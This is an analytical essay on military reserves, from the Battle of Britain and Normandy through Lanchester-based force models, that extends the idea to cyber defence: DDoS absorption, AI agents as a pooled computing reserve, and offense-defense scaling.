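Britain had to decide in the same week whether to commit its own reserve. France was asking for more fighter squadrons, and Hugh Dowding, the head of RAF Fighter Command, wanted to keep them at home. Dowding's official report, *Battle of Britain Despatch* (1946), gives the impression that he persuaded the War Cabinet to refuse. In his introduction to a reprint, the RAF historian Sebastian Cox gives at least as much credit to Cyril Newall, the head of the air force. The day after Dowding made his case, ministers changed their minds and decided to send the equivalent of four more squadrons. Newall persuaded them to accept a shuttle service instead.

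Cox doesn't think Dowding was obviously right. If more squadrons could have stopped the German breakthrough, sending them would also have been the best way to defend Britain, because it would have kept the Luftwaffe, the German air force, out of French airfields. The right decision depended on whether the battle in France was already lost. Even with the limits Newall secured, the RAF lost 386 Hurricanes and 67 Spitfires in the campaign, including the evacuations.

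Ministers couldn't apply Clausewitz's rule of using everything in the decisive battle, because they couldn't yet know which battle would be decisive. Britain could risk holding back reserves partly because the sea made a second battle possible, whereas France had no such barrier behind the Meuse.

### Fighter Command, summer 1940

By the official British dating, the second battle lasted from 10 July to the end of October. In August Fighter Command had roughly 700 serviceable fighters, and the Germans had some 2,500 bombers and fighters within reach. The Germans chose the time and target of each raid, while the defenders had about fifty squadrons spread over all of Britain, most of them too far away to meet any particular raid.

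Radar stations on the coast could detect large formations as they gathered over northern France, which typically gave about twenty minutes of warning. A fighter needed about fifteen minutes to climb to 20,000 feet, leaving perhaps five minutes for everything else. Without radar, Fighter Command would have had to keep patrols in the air all day, wearing out pilots and engines over places where no raid might come.

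The system of control made those few minutes sufficient, by dividing the decisions. Cox describes three levels in his introduction to Dowding:

- Fighter Command's headquarters removed false radar reports, identified each raid and assigned it to one of the regional groups.
- The group decided which squadrons to send up.
- The controller of a sector, a smaller area within the group, guided those squadrons to the raid, and nobody else on the ground spoke to the formation leaders.

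No level of command had more to handle than it could manage, and the commander-in-chief didn't have to approve each interception. Once a raid had crossed the coast, only the volunteers of the Observer Corps could track it. Their reports went to the sector and the group first, because the nearest airfield might be the target and needed to know at once. Controllers had to know where their own aircraft were, so a device in each formation sent a radio signal every fifteen seconds, which ground stations used to locate the formation.

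Trained pilots were the scarcest part of the reserve, because factories replaced aircraft faster than the training schools could replace experienced men. By the end of the battle Dowding had sorted his squadrons into three classes. He kept the first class, and to a lesser extent the second, supplied with fully trained pilots. New pilots joined third-class squadrons to gain experience, while the best pilots in those squadrons moved to the south-east, where most of the fighting was. A count of squadrons would therefore have shown neither the shortage of trained pilots nor the differences in experience between the classes.

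### Meeting raids early or massing first

The commanders of two neighbouring groups disagreed about how to use the warning they had. Keith Park, whose 11 Group covered London and the south-east, sent up squadrons singly or in pairs to intercept the bombers before they reached their targets. Trafford Leigh-Mallory, whose 12 Group lay to the north, wanted to assemble a "Big Wing" of three or more squadrons that would attack together.

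Both arguments are reasonable. A dozen fighters that meet a hundred enemy aircraft may lose heavily and do little damage, and a wing of sixty has a much better chance. But sixty fighters take longer to gather, while the bombers keep flying. The delay mattered especially to Park, because he relied on 12 Group to protect his northern airfields while his own squadrons fought further forward. If the wing arrived late, the Germans might already have bombed the airfields that the defence depended on. The groups had also never settled how to hand over a raid to each other, although exercises in 1939 had exposed the problem.

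In the doctoral thesis *Dowding Should Go*, Ray traces the controversy's growth from 19 August to 7 September and calls the following weeks a battle within a battle. In his report, Dowding sides firmly with Park, though in moderate language, and never names Leigh-Mallory.

The number of aircraft each side claimed to have shot down can't settle the matter. Cox notes that the British defences overclaimed by about a third between early August and early October, and that the German losses Dowding reports for 15 September are 2.5 times too high. Large formations probably made overclaiming worse, since several pilots could fire at the same bomber and each report it destroyed.

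The best size for a response depended on how long the raiders took to reach their target. They could reach an airfield in Kent within minutes of crossing the coast, so only an early response by a few squadrons could protect it. London is further inland, so when the Germans turned to the capital in September, a wing from Duxford, about 75 kilometres north of London, had more time to form up. On 15 September, five squadrons flying together reached the battle over the city. Park also paired his squadrons more often when he had time.

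The Luftwaffe never won control of the air over southern England. If it had, Hitler would probably have risked an invasion, according to the British official history, *The Defense of the United Kingdom* (Collier, 1957). British detection and decision-making contributed most to the Luftwaffe's failure, since British fighters climbed no faster than German ones.

The Germans also made Fighter Command's job easier. They bombed the radar stations in mid-August and then stopped, though Cox thinks that systematic attacks would have seriously damaged the whole system. In the week of 12 to 19 August they claimed to have destroyed 4.5 times as many aircraft as the British lost. By early September such errors had convinced them that Fighter Command was nearly finished, which encouraged them to shift their attacks to London. The battle shows that a well-informed reserve can beat a larger attacker who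 mostly leaves its sources of information alone, but it is weaker evidence about an attacker who attacks those sources first.

### Normandy, June 1944

By the spring of 1944 the Germans knew that the Allies would invade France, but not where. They had ten armoured or mechanised divisions in the country to repel a landing.

Gerd von Rundstedt, the commander in the west, wanted to keep most of the armored divisions well inland, where they would be out of range of Allied naval guns and could attack together once it was clear where the main landing was. Erwin Rommel, who commanded the army group on the Channel coast, had fought under Allied air attack in North Africa and expected that aircraft would prevent the divisions from completing a long march. He wanted them close to the beaches, ready to strike in the first day or two. Hitler compromised by giving Rommel three divisions, sending three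 to southern France, and keeping four in a reserve that only the high command could release.

The first paratroops landed soon after midnight on 6 June, and the first troops came ashore about six hours later. By the end of the day some 156,000 Allied soldiers were in France. Only one armoured division, the 21st Panzer near Caen, was close enough to attack them in strength that day. Part of it reached the sea that evening through a gap between a British and a Canadian beach, but it was too weak to stay.

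Before dawn, Rundstedt's headquarters ordered two divisions of the reserve towards the coast without waiting for permission. The high command stopped them and did not release them until the afternoon, about ten hours later. One went into action near Caen on 7 June. The other, the Panzer Lehr Division, had to cover about 150 kilometres under air attack and reached the front on 8 June or later. Another division took about two weeks to travel some 700 kilometres from the Toulouse area, with bridges down, railways sabotaged and aircraft overhead.

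The Germans lost the first day to making decisions and much of the rest of the week to moving troops, but they took longest to work out whether this was the main attack. The Allies had invented an army group in south-east England, with dummy equipment, false radio traffic and a real general, George Patton, in command. The Germans expected it to land near Calais, so they treated Normandy as a possible diversion and kept most of the Fifteenth Army around Calais into July. The high command even stopped one of its reserve armoured divisions from going to Normandy, in case it was needed further north.

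Clausewitz had expected an invasion on this scale to be hard to conceal. In both 1940 and 1944 the defenders knew for months that a very large attack was coming, but they still misjudged its main direction. In 1944 much of the Germans' information was what the Allies wanted them to have.

Rommel had no better way than Rundstedt of knowing where the landing would come, though people often say he was right about the armour because air attack on the roads did roughly what he had predicted. If he had spread all ten divisions along the coast from the Netherlands to Brittany, perhaps two or three would have been near the right beaches, and the rest would have had to make the same marches under the same aircraft. Rundstedt's plan needed free movement behind the front, which the Germans no longer had. Hitler's compromise did not properly test either plan, because it left one division within reach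 on the first day and left the decision about the reserve to a headquarters hundreds of kilometres away.

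## How much force must stay on every front to buy time for the reserve?

Jomini's 20 battalions had to delay 50 while the main army won elsewhere, and the force Frederick left in Silesia lost its battle before he could get back. A defender with a reserve faces the same problem on every front. Each holding force has to hold out until the reserve arrives, but making these forces larger leaves more units on fronts that aren't attacked.

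### The arithmetic of a holding force

Suppose a holding force of h units can delay any attack, even one by the attacker's whole force, until help arrives. With n fronts, the defender needs nh units in place. If the attacker sends all A of its units to one front, the h units there need A − h more to match it, since ties still go to the defender. The total is

nh + (A − h).

If an attacker has 100 units and the defender holds each of ten fronts with 20, the defender needs 200 units in place and 80 in reserve, or 280 in all. The formula also gives both totals from the earlier example, 1,000 units when forces are committed in advance (h = 100) and 100 when they can move instantly (h = 0).

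Without a reserve, the defender would have 28 of the same 280 units on each front, and an attack by 29 would succeed. The historian Trevor Dupuy argued similarly about real armies in a 1987 book that the Dupuy Institute quotes. He called linear defence "disastrously vulnerable" and rejected the claim that an outnumbered force can't spare firepower to sit idle in reserve.

Dividing the attack reduces the number of reserves the defender needs, because every extra front the attacker strikes brings another holding force into the fight. If the attacker sends 50 units to each of two fronts, each front needs 30 more defenders, so 60 of the 80 in reserve are enough. If it sends 25 to each of four fronts, the defender needs only 20 from the reserve.

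The formula assumes that the holding force is still intact when the reserve arrives. If the attacker has already destroyed it, the reserve must be 100 units and the total rises to 300.

A slower reserve requires a much larger total force than that. Each unit added to the holding force must be added on all ten fronts but reduces the reserve by only one unit, so the total rises by nine. Suppose each front needs five units for every hour it must hold, so 20 units can hold for four hours. Each extra hour of response time then adds 45 units to the total, and a reserve that takes 20 hours to arrive saves nothing. The number of fronts also matters again, since fifty fronts with a holding force of 20 on each need 1,080 units in total.

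### How long a small force lasts

The figure of five units an hour was arbitrary. A common way to get a better one is to use the Lanchester equations, combat models that the engineer Frederick Lanchester and the Russian scientist Osipov developed independently. In the square-law version, each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it.

Davis (1995), in the RAND report *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, combines the square law with an old rule of thumb that a defender in prepared positions on good ground breaks even against three times its number. Breaking even means that both sides lose the same percentage of their strength per hour. Under the square law, this requires each defending unit to do nine times as much damage as each attacking unit.

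These two assumptions let us rework the ten-front example. Suppose 20 units last one day against 100. By the same equations, 11 units last half a day and 29 last two days, while 33 and a third can hold out without the reserve. The table gives the smallest force that holds every front, assuming the reserve arrives just as the holding force is used up and then fights with the same advantage.

| Response time | Holding force on each front | Reserve | Total |
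|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| Half a day | 11 | 31 | 143 |
| One day | 20 | 27 | 227 |
| Two days | 29 | 16 | 310 |
| Too slow to help | 33 | 0 | 333 |

The first half-day of response time reduces the reserve's savings far more than any later half-day. The reserve still saves about a third of the force with a one-day response, but only 7% with a two-day response.

Even that may be optimistic, because troops who have just arrived rarely have prepared positions. If the reserve has to fight on equal terms, the defender needs 280 units for a one-day response, the same as in the simple formula. A two-day response requires 341, more than the defender would need with no reserve.

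*Generalization of the model of conflict between two armed groups* (2008) describes a similar cut-off in a single battle. In its model, a force attacks one a fifth its size that has reserves to bring in. Whether the smaller force wins depends on how many reserves it has and how quickly they enter, and a reserve large enough to win still fails if it enters too slowly.

### What concentration is worth before the reserve arrives

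Davis asked what the three-to-one rule on one front implies for a whole theatre of war. In his nominal case, each side keeps a third of its force in reserve. The attacker concentrates on a fifth of the fronts and keeps two units for every three defenders on the rest. It then breaks even with only 1.6 times the defender's total strength, because that gives it about 5.5 to 1 where it concentrates. In his other cases, the break-even ratio of total strength ranges from 1.2 to 2.1.

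Those figures leave out reinforcement during the battle. Davis adds it by having both sides commit their reserves over one period and move troops from other fronts over a longer one. If the battle ends well before the reserves are committed, the break-even ratio stays at about 1.5. In a longer battle the average ratio rises sharply, and eventually both sides have all their troops on the main fronts and the attacker's head start matters little.

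Davis thinks moving troops between fronts could easily take ten times as long as committing the reserve, given bad terrain, supply problems, confused intelligence and commanders who disagree. A defender who can break off a fight and form up again further back gains time. Davis considers this control over the pace of battle even more valuable than prepared positions. But mobile warfare can take away the defender's three-to-one advantage, and without that advantage the attacker's break-even ratio for the theatre falls to 0.8 or 0.9.

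### Depth as a way of buying time

In the late 1980s many Western analysts believed that a successful defence needed at least one division for every 25 to 30 kilometres of front, however small the attacking army was. If so, NATO could hardly cut its forces in Germany. Biddle, Gray and colleagues (1991) concluded in *Defense at Low Force Levels*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, that no such minimum exists if the defender changes how it fights.

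In one model, the attacker masses at one point and tries to break through before the defender's reserves arrive. The ground limits how many attackers can fit into the first wave, so if both armies shrink by half, the first wave stays the same size while the line it hits is half as strong. Shrinking both armies by the same proportion therefore tends to favour the attacker.

The defender can make up for this with depth, by placing its forward troops in successive positions far behind the border. Depth slows the attacker and wears it down, but it also puts fewer defenders within range at any moment. As armies shrink, the best defence in the model has more depth, a larger share of troops in reserve and more counterattacks. A defender that keeps the shallow layout suited to a large army collapses once it has fewer than about 40,000 armoured vehicles, or their equivalent, on an 850-kilometre front.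 The supposed minimum is therefore roughly right only for a defender that doesn't adapt its layout as its army shrinks.

For 1988, the model's best plan for NATO put 42% of its forces forward, to a depth of 26.5 kilometres, and held the other 58% in reserve. The Warsaw Pact, with 1.65 times NATO's strength, gained 72 kilometres without breaking through. When both sides were equal under the arms-control limits then about to take effect, the gain fell to 31 kilometres. Halving both sides' forces from that level raised the gain to 54 kilometres, and halving them again left it at 52, because the attacker was running out of troops to hold the ground it took. In the worst published case, NATO was at half its limit and the Soviet Union at its full limit, and the Soviet army gained 116 kilometres even without its East European allies.

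Biddle and colleagues assume that the reserves get their orders about four hours after the attack starts, with one hour for the commander to decide and three for the staff to organise the move. This assumes that the commander recognises the main attack immediately, which the German high command failed to do in 1944. If the reserves could start moving 36 hours before the attack, the size of the armies would hardly matter over most of the range. Biddle and colleagues doubt that such warning is realistic, since an attacker could change direction in less time.

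An attacker also can't win the race against the reserve just by advancing faster. The best assault speed in the 1988 case was 1.4 kilometres an hour. At 4 kilometres an hour, the attackers lost so many troops that they gained 32 kilometres instead of 72. Minefields and other barriers further increase the losses from moving fast, so the attacker's best response is to slow down, which gives the reserve more time.

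### Biddle's model and the war in Georgia

In the 1991 study, faster reserves always help because they arrive at a rate equal to their density behind the front multiplied by their speed. Stephen Biddle's later work makes the benefit of speed less certain. In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle argues that how armies use their forces matters more than numbers or equipment, because it determines whether troops survive modern firepower. Armies that use what he calls the modern system rely on cover, concealment and dispersion, with depth and reserves behind the front.

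The book's formal model works out how much ground an attacker gains and compares it with the depth of the defence. If the gain is larger, the attacker has broken through. The main variables are:

- the numbers and the age of the equipment on each side
- the width of the theatre and the depth of the defence
- the share of the defender's forward troops exposed to fire
- the speed of the assault
- the speed of the defender's reserves

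*Blitzkrieg reconsidered?* (2015) applies this model to the five-day war of August 2008, in which Russian forces broke through the Georgian army in and around South Ossetia. Russia had more equipment, but Georgia's was slightly newer. The article estimates that Georgian reserves could move 200 kilometres a day, based on a brigade that was ready to fight 150 kilometres away 18 hours after receiving its orders. It also assumes that half of Georgia's forward troops were exposed.

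With those values, the model predicts that Georgia should have held. The Russians advanced 20 to 60 kilometres in a day, depending on which move counts as the assault, and even 20 is far faster than an attacker can advance in the model and still break through. As in the 1991 study, attackers who hurry should lose too many troops. The model predicts a Russian breakthrough only if 95% of the Georgian forward troops were exposed.

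The article then assumes the Russians attack at the speed that would have gained them the most ground. Even at that speed, cutting Georgian exposure by 10% is enough to contain the offensive, as is slowing the Georgian reserves from 200 to 80 kilometres a day.

Oddly, slower reserves make a breakthrough harder in the model, according to *Blitzkrieg reconsidered?*, which refers readers to Biddle's book for the derivation. The most likely reason is that troops who drive fast along roads are easy targets for aircraft and artillery, as the Panzer Lehr Division found in Normandy, while troops who move dispersed and under cover arrive later but in better condition. This explanation is an inference from the book's general argument, not a result from its equations.

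The ten-front example shows how such an effect could work. Suppose a reserve on a fast march loses half its strength on the way, and each front needs a holding force of 20. For 80 units to arrive, 160 must set out, which brings the total to 360. A slower march with no losses needs a reserve of only 80, so it takes fewer units overall as long as the holding force needed to cover the extra delay stays below 28 on each front.

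The Georgian figure is therefore poor evidence that reserves should move slowly in general. The article's lowest estimate of the real Georgian speed, after allowing for combat conditions, is about 100 kilometres a day, so 80 kilometres a day is a value for testing the model rather than an estimate of the brigade's speed.

### Objections to the models

*Blitzkrieg reconsidered?* attributes the wrong prediction to what the model leaves out. It argues that shock destroyed the morale and cohesion of Georgian units, so they couldn't perform as well as their tactics allowed. This would matter for any plan that relies on a holding force, since troops who run at first contact don't delay the attacker.

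Biddle's model has two partial defences. The article says the model works least well when both armies lack the modern system, especially if neither has an overwhelming advantage, so Georgia was a hard case. The assumed exposure of 50% may also be too low for troops who had no prepared positions, though 95% seems extreme. One war isn't enough evidence to tell whether the model's error comes from leaving out morale or from a bad estimate of exposure.

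A model that can fail in this way still improves on earlier theory. Biddle (1989), in *The State of Knowledge on the Determinants of Offensiveness and Defensiveness*, found little military theory stated clearly enough to test. The 1991 study tested its equations against JANUS, a more detailed combat simulation, but agreement with another model is weaker support than agreement with real battles.

The square law has more serious problems. Davis calls Lanchester equations with constant coefficients a poor basis for describing most combat, partly because a losing side usually breaks off before it is destroyed. He still uses them because they show simply why concentrating forces helps. RAND's larger models used a rule, loosely fitted to historical data, in which the ratio of the two sides' percentage losses varies with the force ratio to the power of 1.6 instead of 2. Osipov had already considered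 a power of 1.5, according to *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026). The exact holding forces in the table would change under such a rule.

The three-to-one rule is also less well supported than its fame suggests. Davis found it difficult to locate any authoritative source that justifies it in detail, and political scientists and Dupuy argued about it in print in 1989. Davis thinks the rule holds roughly when one army makes a frontal attack on the prepared positions of an equally competent army. Even then, he thinks break-even is better understood as an even chance of winning or losing than as a stalemate.

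Decisions are harder to model than movement. *Optimising structure in a networked Lanchester Model for Fires and Manoeuvre* (2021) lets a force shift its strength between connected units during a battle, and finds that a force with a well-designed network can beat an opponent of equal size that has more firepower. But units in that model move by a fixed rule, so it leaves out the need to assess the situation and wait for permission. *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (2023) adds command to the equations and sets a defender spread over 50 connected positions against an attacker massed on five. In that fictitious case, tying the defender's units too closely together made the defender worse at responding to the attacker's decisions and weaker in combat.

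## Can computing power be held and moved like a reserve?

Frederick's army in 1757 and the German divisions sent to Normandy in 1944 lost days or weeks to marching, but a data centre can switch jobs without moving a machine. Someone in one city can also run a program on a computer in another almost immediately. If distance were the only obstacle, a defender with enough chips would have something close to the perfect reserve in the ten-front example.

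General computing capacity is easy to move between uses, but defending a particular system also takes permission to enter it, knowledge of how it works and sometimes a person on site, all of which are much slower to move. Large networks already use reserve capacity to stop floods of internet traffic, which is easier than stopping break-ins because it takes little besides the capacity.

### Switching a data centre to defence

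Suppose a hospital network is under attack, and a company offers part of its data centre to run AI agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks.

The company first has to free the chips. Cloud providers already sell cheap capacity that they can take back at short notice. Amazon gives customers two minutes' warning and Google gives 30 seconds. Interrupting the training of an AI model is more disruptive, because the run loses whatever it has computed since it last saved its progress.

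The chips must then load a model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A group of servers can load it in 100 seconds at 10 gigabytes a second, or in about 17 minutes if it comes from distant storage at 1 gigabyte a second. Many groups can load at the same time if the storage can keep up. Chips that are already running the model for paying customers can skip this step and switch to different work, so new agents can start within seconds.

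At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, a thousand chips cost a modest $48,000 per day.

The agents now need access to the hospital's network and accounts that let them read activity logs and block connections. Software can create an account in seconds, but somebody at the hospital has to approve it, and lawyers may have to settle who is liable if an agent shuts down the wrong machine. Without a prior agreement, the approval and legal work can easily take longer than all the computing steps combined.

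Caution is reasonable here, since a defender has more to lose from a mistake. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) points out that unreliable AI favours attackers, who suffer less from failures and may not mind collateral damage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict, including defenders' need for reliability and their heavier bureaucracy. Both of these slow a defender's decision to let in an outside reserve.

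An agent can gain some local knowledge by reading. It can get through a million words of documentation in minutes, if the hospital has written that documentation and kept it up to date. But the agent also has to know what normal activity looks like, and it can't learn that from records nobody kept. The hospital may never have documented that an old server in the basement controls the ventilation of an operating theatre.

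Finally, some responses are physical. Someone may have to unplug a machine, fetch a backup from a vault or run a hospital ward on paper records, and extra computing power doesn't speed up that work.

A defender can do much of the slow work in advance by signing contracts, creating dormant accounts and rehearsing with the outside agents. The reserve is then partly committed, since its chips can go anywhere but are immediately useful only on fronts that have prepared for them. Standing access also creates a new risk, because anyone who steals the reserve's credentials can enter every system that accepts them.

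### Absorbing floods of traffic

Defence against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks is the clearest working example of a computing reserve. In a DDoS attack, the attacker uses thousands or millions of hijacked devices, called a botnet, to send a website or network more traffic than it can handle.

The largest such attack reported by Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects internet traffic, peaked at 31.4 terabits per second (Tbps) and lasted 35 seconds. The Hacker News (2026) dates it to November 2025 and attributes it to AISURU/Kimwolf, a botnet of more than two million Android devices, mostly off-brand television boxes. Cloudflare's reports on the first nine months of 2026 mention no larger attack.

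Cloudflare reports having had far more capacity than this attack could fill. Its *500 Tbps of capacity* (2026) puts the combined capacity of its connections to other networks, in more than 330 cities, at 500 Tbps. Ordinary traffic uses a fraction of this even at its peak, and the company calls the rest "our DDoS budget". The record flood would have filled about 6% of the total.

But the total averages only 1.5 Tbps per city, so a 31.4 Tbps flood arriving in one typical city would overwhelm it, however much capacity was free elsewhere. The defence therefore depends on anycast, a routing method in which many data centres announce the same internet address and each packet of data goes to a nearby one. Even though the attacker aims at a single address, traffic from each hijacked device goes to a site near that device.

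*Defending the Internet* (Yoachimik, 2025) describes how Cloudflare stopped an attack of 7.3 terabits per second in May 2025. The attack targeted a single IP address belonging to a hosting company, and the traffic came from more than 122,000 addresses in 161 countries. Cloudflare shared the work among 477 data centres in 293 locations, so each handled an average of about 15 gigabits per second.

In the Blotto games, the defender had to move units to wherever the attacker concentrated. Here routing disperses the attack before it arrives, so the defender's units can stay where they are. The attacker can still concentrate if its devices are close together. Brazil and Vietnam each sent about a quarter of the May 2025 traffic, and each share, about 1.8 Tbps, exceeded Cloudflare's average capacity per city in 2026. A network that relies on this routing therefore needs extra capacity, or several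 sites, wherever hijacked devices are common.

Cloudflare's servers also have to tell the flood from real visitors. According to Yoachimik, each server samples the packets it receives and looks for shared features. When enough packets match a pattern, the server writes a rule to drop them, then removes the rule after the attack. Servers share the patterns they find, and Cloudflare claims a new rule reaches every data centre within seconds. No engineer had to step in during the 31.4 Tbps attack.

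All these figures come from a company that sells the protection, and they are not entirely consistent. Cloudflare says in its post on capacity that it blocked over 5,000 attacks on the day of the record, while its average for 2025 was 5,376 an hour. But Microsoft has claimed a comparable success for its Azure cloud service. According to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft Mitigates the Largest Cloud DDoS Attack Ever Recorded* (2025), Microsoft reported that an October 2025 attack on a single endpoint in Australia reached 15.72 Tbps and came from more than 500,000 addresses.

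Sharing this reserve among many customers makes it affordable. In its third-quarter report, Cloudflare (2026) counted 18.2 million attacks on its network, 98% of them below 1 gigabit per second, though even those can overwhelm an ordinary server. It blocked 272.6 petabytes at the network level over the quarter, an average of about 0.27 Tbps. The record flood was more than a hundred times that average. A website that had to prepare for such a peak alone would need equipment that was almost always idle. Cloudflare estimates that it serves more than 20% of the web, so it can spread the cost widely, and its servers carry customers' normal traffic when they aren't blocking attacks.

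Floods are an unusually good case for a mobile defence. The customer's traffic already runs through the network, so the defender needs no new permission. The servers can recognise a flood from its volume and its packets, without understanding the customer's business. The damage is usually temporary, although Cloudflare (2026) warns that services can take hours or days to recover fully. Another 500 Tbps of capacity would not stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, because he sends very little traffic.

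### What more tokens buy

To be useful against intruders, computing power has to help defenders find weaknesses, interpret alerts and repair damage. Researchers usually measure an AI agent's computing use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. They have better evidence on how much extra tokens help attackers than on how much they help defenders.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on private cyber tasks with different token budgets. Both older and newer models succeeded more often with larger budgets, but the newer ones kept improving at budgets where the older ones gained little. The budgets spanned several orders of magnitude, so a visible improvement can require many times as many tokens. In AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when given higher budgets.

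The same pattern appeared in longer attacks on simulated networks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains beyond that. AISI also cautioned that these networks are easier targets than real ones. Its results show that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to them.

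These curves suggest that security could come to depend on outspending the attacker. If an attacker who spends $1,000 on tokens finds flaws that one who spends $100 misses, the defender has to spend at least $1,000 on the same search first. As in the ten-front problem, a defender with ten separate systems has to spend $10,000, while the attacker can spend $1,000 on whichever system it chooses.

Withers makes a similar argument about AI in general. Most automated security tools have needed little computing power, so defenders could run them everywhere. If the best AI is expensive to run, defenders may not be able to afford it for everything they own, while attackers can still afford to use it against the part they choose.

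A reserve is a possible answer to Withers. Suppose a defender has 1,000 systems, and a strong agent costs $10 an hour to run. Running one on every system costs $10,000 an hour. If the defender instead runs a simple monitor on each system at 10 cents an hour and keeps 20 strong agents ready to go wherever a monitor raises an alarm, the total is $300 an hour. The monitors act as small holding forces, and the saving is real only if they notice the attack and the strong agents arrive in time.

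The defender also benefits because a flaw stays repaired after the agents move on, whereas a border post stops nobody once its soldiers leave. A defender with time can therefore search ten systems one after another with the computing power needed to search one. If all ten run the same software, one search and one repair may be enough for all of them. The benefit fades as new code brings new flaws, and it depends on owners installing the repair.

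It is less clear that extra tokens help once an attack has begun. *The Decoder*, reporting on AISI's work, says that more computing helps most when agents can check their own results, for example by testing an exploit, and hardly at all when feedback is missing or late. An attacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked, but a defender who has removed one intruder may not know for weeks whether there was another.

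*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared attacking and defending agents directly. Attacking agents succeeded more often the more they spent. On defense, the strongest models came close to their best results within about 20 tool calls (single uses of a program, such as a search or a command). A weaker model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, made more than 100 calls but levelled off at a lower score.

The quality of the model counted for more than the amount of work it did, which suggests that adding chips is unlikely to win a difficult defence. It also means that each incident may need little computing, so a modest reserve could handle many at once. However, the defensive tasks may have been too short to reward more effort, and a real incident in an unfamiliar network could well take longer.

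### When both sides spend more

If AI makes searching for flaws easier, attackers and defenders will both do more of it. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked who gains when both sides invest more. In simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software, they found that growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later. They called this "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

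This happens because attackers look for gaps. When both sides invest very little, a defence is full of gaps, but the attacker rarely finds or exploits one. As investment rises, the attacker's ability to find gaps at first improves faster than the defender can close them. With enough investment on both sides, few gaps remain, and extra effort by the attacker mostly turns up ones the defender has already closed. The 1991 NATO study found the same problem with force reductions, where shrinking both armies in proportion tended to help the attacker.

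A stripped-down version of the software case shows the turn. Suppose a program has a fixed number of flaws, and each side independently has the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, and the attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender missed. For any single flaw the chance of that is p(1 − p), so with N flaws the attacker gets in with probability

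1 − [1 − p(1 − p)]^N.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker gets in, 10 flaws | Attacker gets in, 100 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10% | 61% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 61% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 9.5% |

The attacker does best when each side finds half the flaws. Beyond that point, more searching by both sides helps the defender, but a program with 100 flaws is safe only after an extremely thorough search.

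How much spending this takes depends on how hard the last flaws are to find. If a search finds each remaining flaw at a constant rate, finding 99% of them takes less than seven times as much work as finding half. AISI's results on attacking tasks suggest a steeper increase, in which each further gain may need several times the budget. They don't show how steep the increase is for real software, because solving a set task isn't the same as finding every flaw in a program.

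Two of the assumptions probably matter more than the rest. If both sides use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps a defender who searches first. The calculation also treats a flaw as fixed as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, somebody has to write a repair, test it and install it on every affected machine, and extra computing power speeds up writing and testing more than installation.

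All this favours using spare computing power before an attack. During an attack, defenders who use it to look for the flaw the intruder exploited are searching for something the intruder already knows. They will often do better to cut the intruder's connection first.

### The attacker's chips and the cost of idle ones

Attackers can move computing power as easily as defenders can. They can rent it, steal it or switch it from one target to the next. The movement game showed that equal mobility doesn't in itself help a defender who has to move first. Attackers also need less permission, since they can attack the hospital without being given an account.

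Cheap computing may even remove the attacker's need to concentrate. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that a shortage of skilled people used to limit attackers to a few valuable targets or to crude automated attacks on many. AI agents can tailor attacks to thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, so an attacker can profit from a very low success rate. If each attempt costs $5 and one in a thousand brings in $10,000, then 10,000 attempts cost $50,000 and earn $100,000.

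That sort of attack is spread over so many fronts that defenders have no single place to send a reserve. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build attacking agents, run them only in controlled environments, and use what they learn to train purely defensive agents. Like the search for flaws, their proposal relies on preparation.

A reserve also costs the defender money while it sits idle. At $2 per chip per hour, 10,000 idle chips forgo about $175 million in revenue a year. Few companies will accept that to protect other people, so a realistic reserve consists mostly of chips doing work that can wait. Those whose work is interrupted then bear the cost, and only when an attack comes. Whose jobs stop, and who has the authority to stop them, must be settled beforehand to avoid arguing about revenue during the attack.

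Lohn's review shows how hard it is to add up these effects. It collects nine arguments for the defender alongside the nine for the attacker, including that defenders shape their own networks, can observe them and can place resources there. It concludes that AI will strengthen some arguments and weaken others, and that there is no single answer for cyber conflict as a whole.

### One reserve for many defenders

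Small organisations can't keep specialists waiting for an attack, so it makes sense for them to share response teams. Suppose 100 organisations each have a 1% chance of needing help in any given week. If those chances are independent, four teams are enough in more than 99% of weeks. Without sharing, the organisations would need 100 teams for the same readiness.

Now suppose all 100 organisations share a flaw, and in one week out of a hundred an attacker uses it against all of them. Each organisation's risk is still 1% a week, but when the attack comes, the four teams can help four organisations and the other 96 get no help. The NotPetya malware of 2017 came close to this. It first hit Ukrainian businesses, then spread around the world and did more than $10 billion of damage, as Withers recalls.

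Simultaneous attacks strain flood protection less than they strain teams of people, or agents that must learn each victim's system separately, because the load on flood protection depends on total traffic, not the number of victims. An attacker who splits 30 Tbps among 100 customers of the same network gives that network no more traffic to absorb than if all of it had gone to one customer.

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve, set up under the Cyber Solidarity Act that took effect in February 2025, is a pooled reserve of the second kind. It consists of private security companies contracted in advance to help with serious incidents. Member states, EU institutions and some associated countries can call on them. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the reserve. Its budget is €36 million over three years, or about €440,000 a year for each of the 27 member states.

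The act addresses several of the problems above. When requests compete, officials rank them by criteria such as the severity of the incident, the kind of organisation affected and the risk of its spreading across borders. Contracted hours not needed for emergencies can go to preventive work such as security testing, so the companies aren't paid just to wait.

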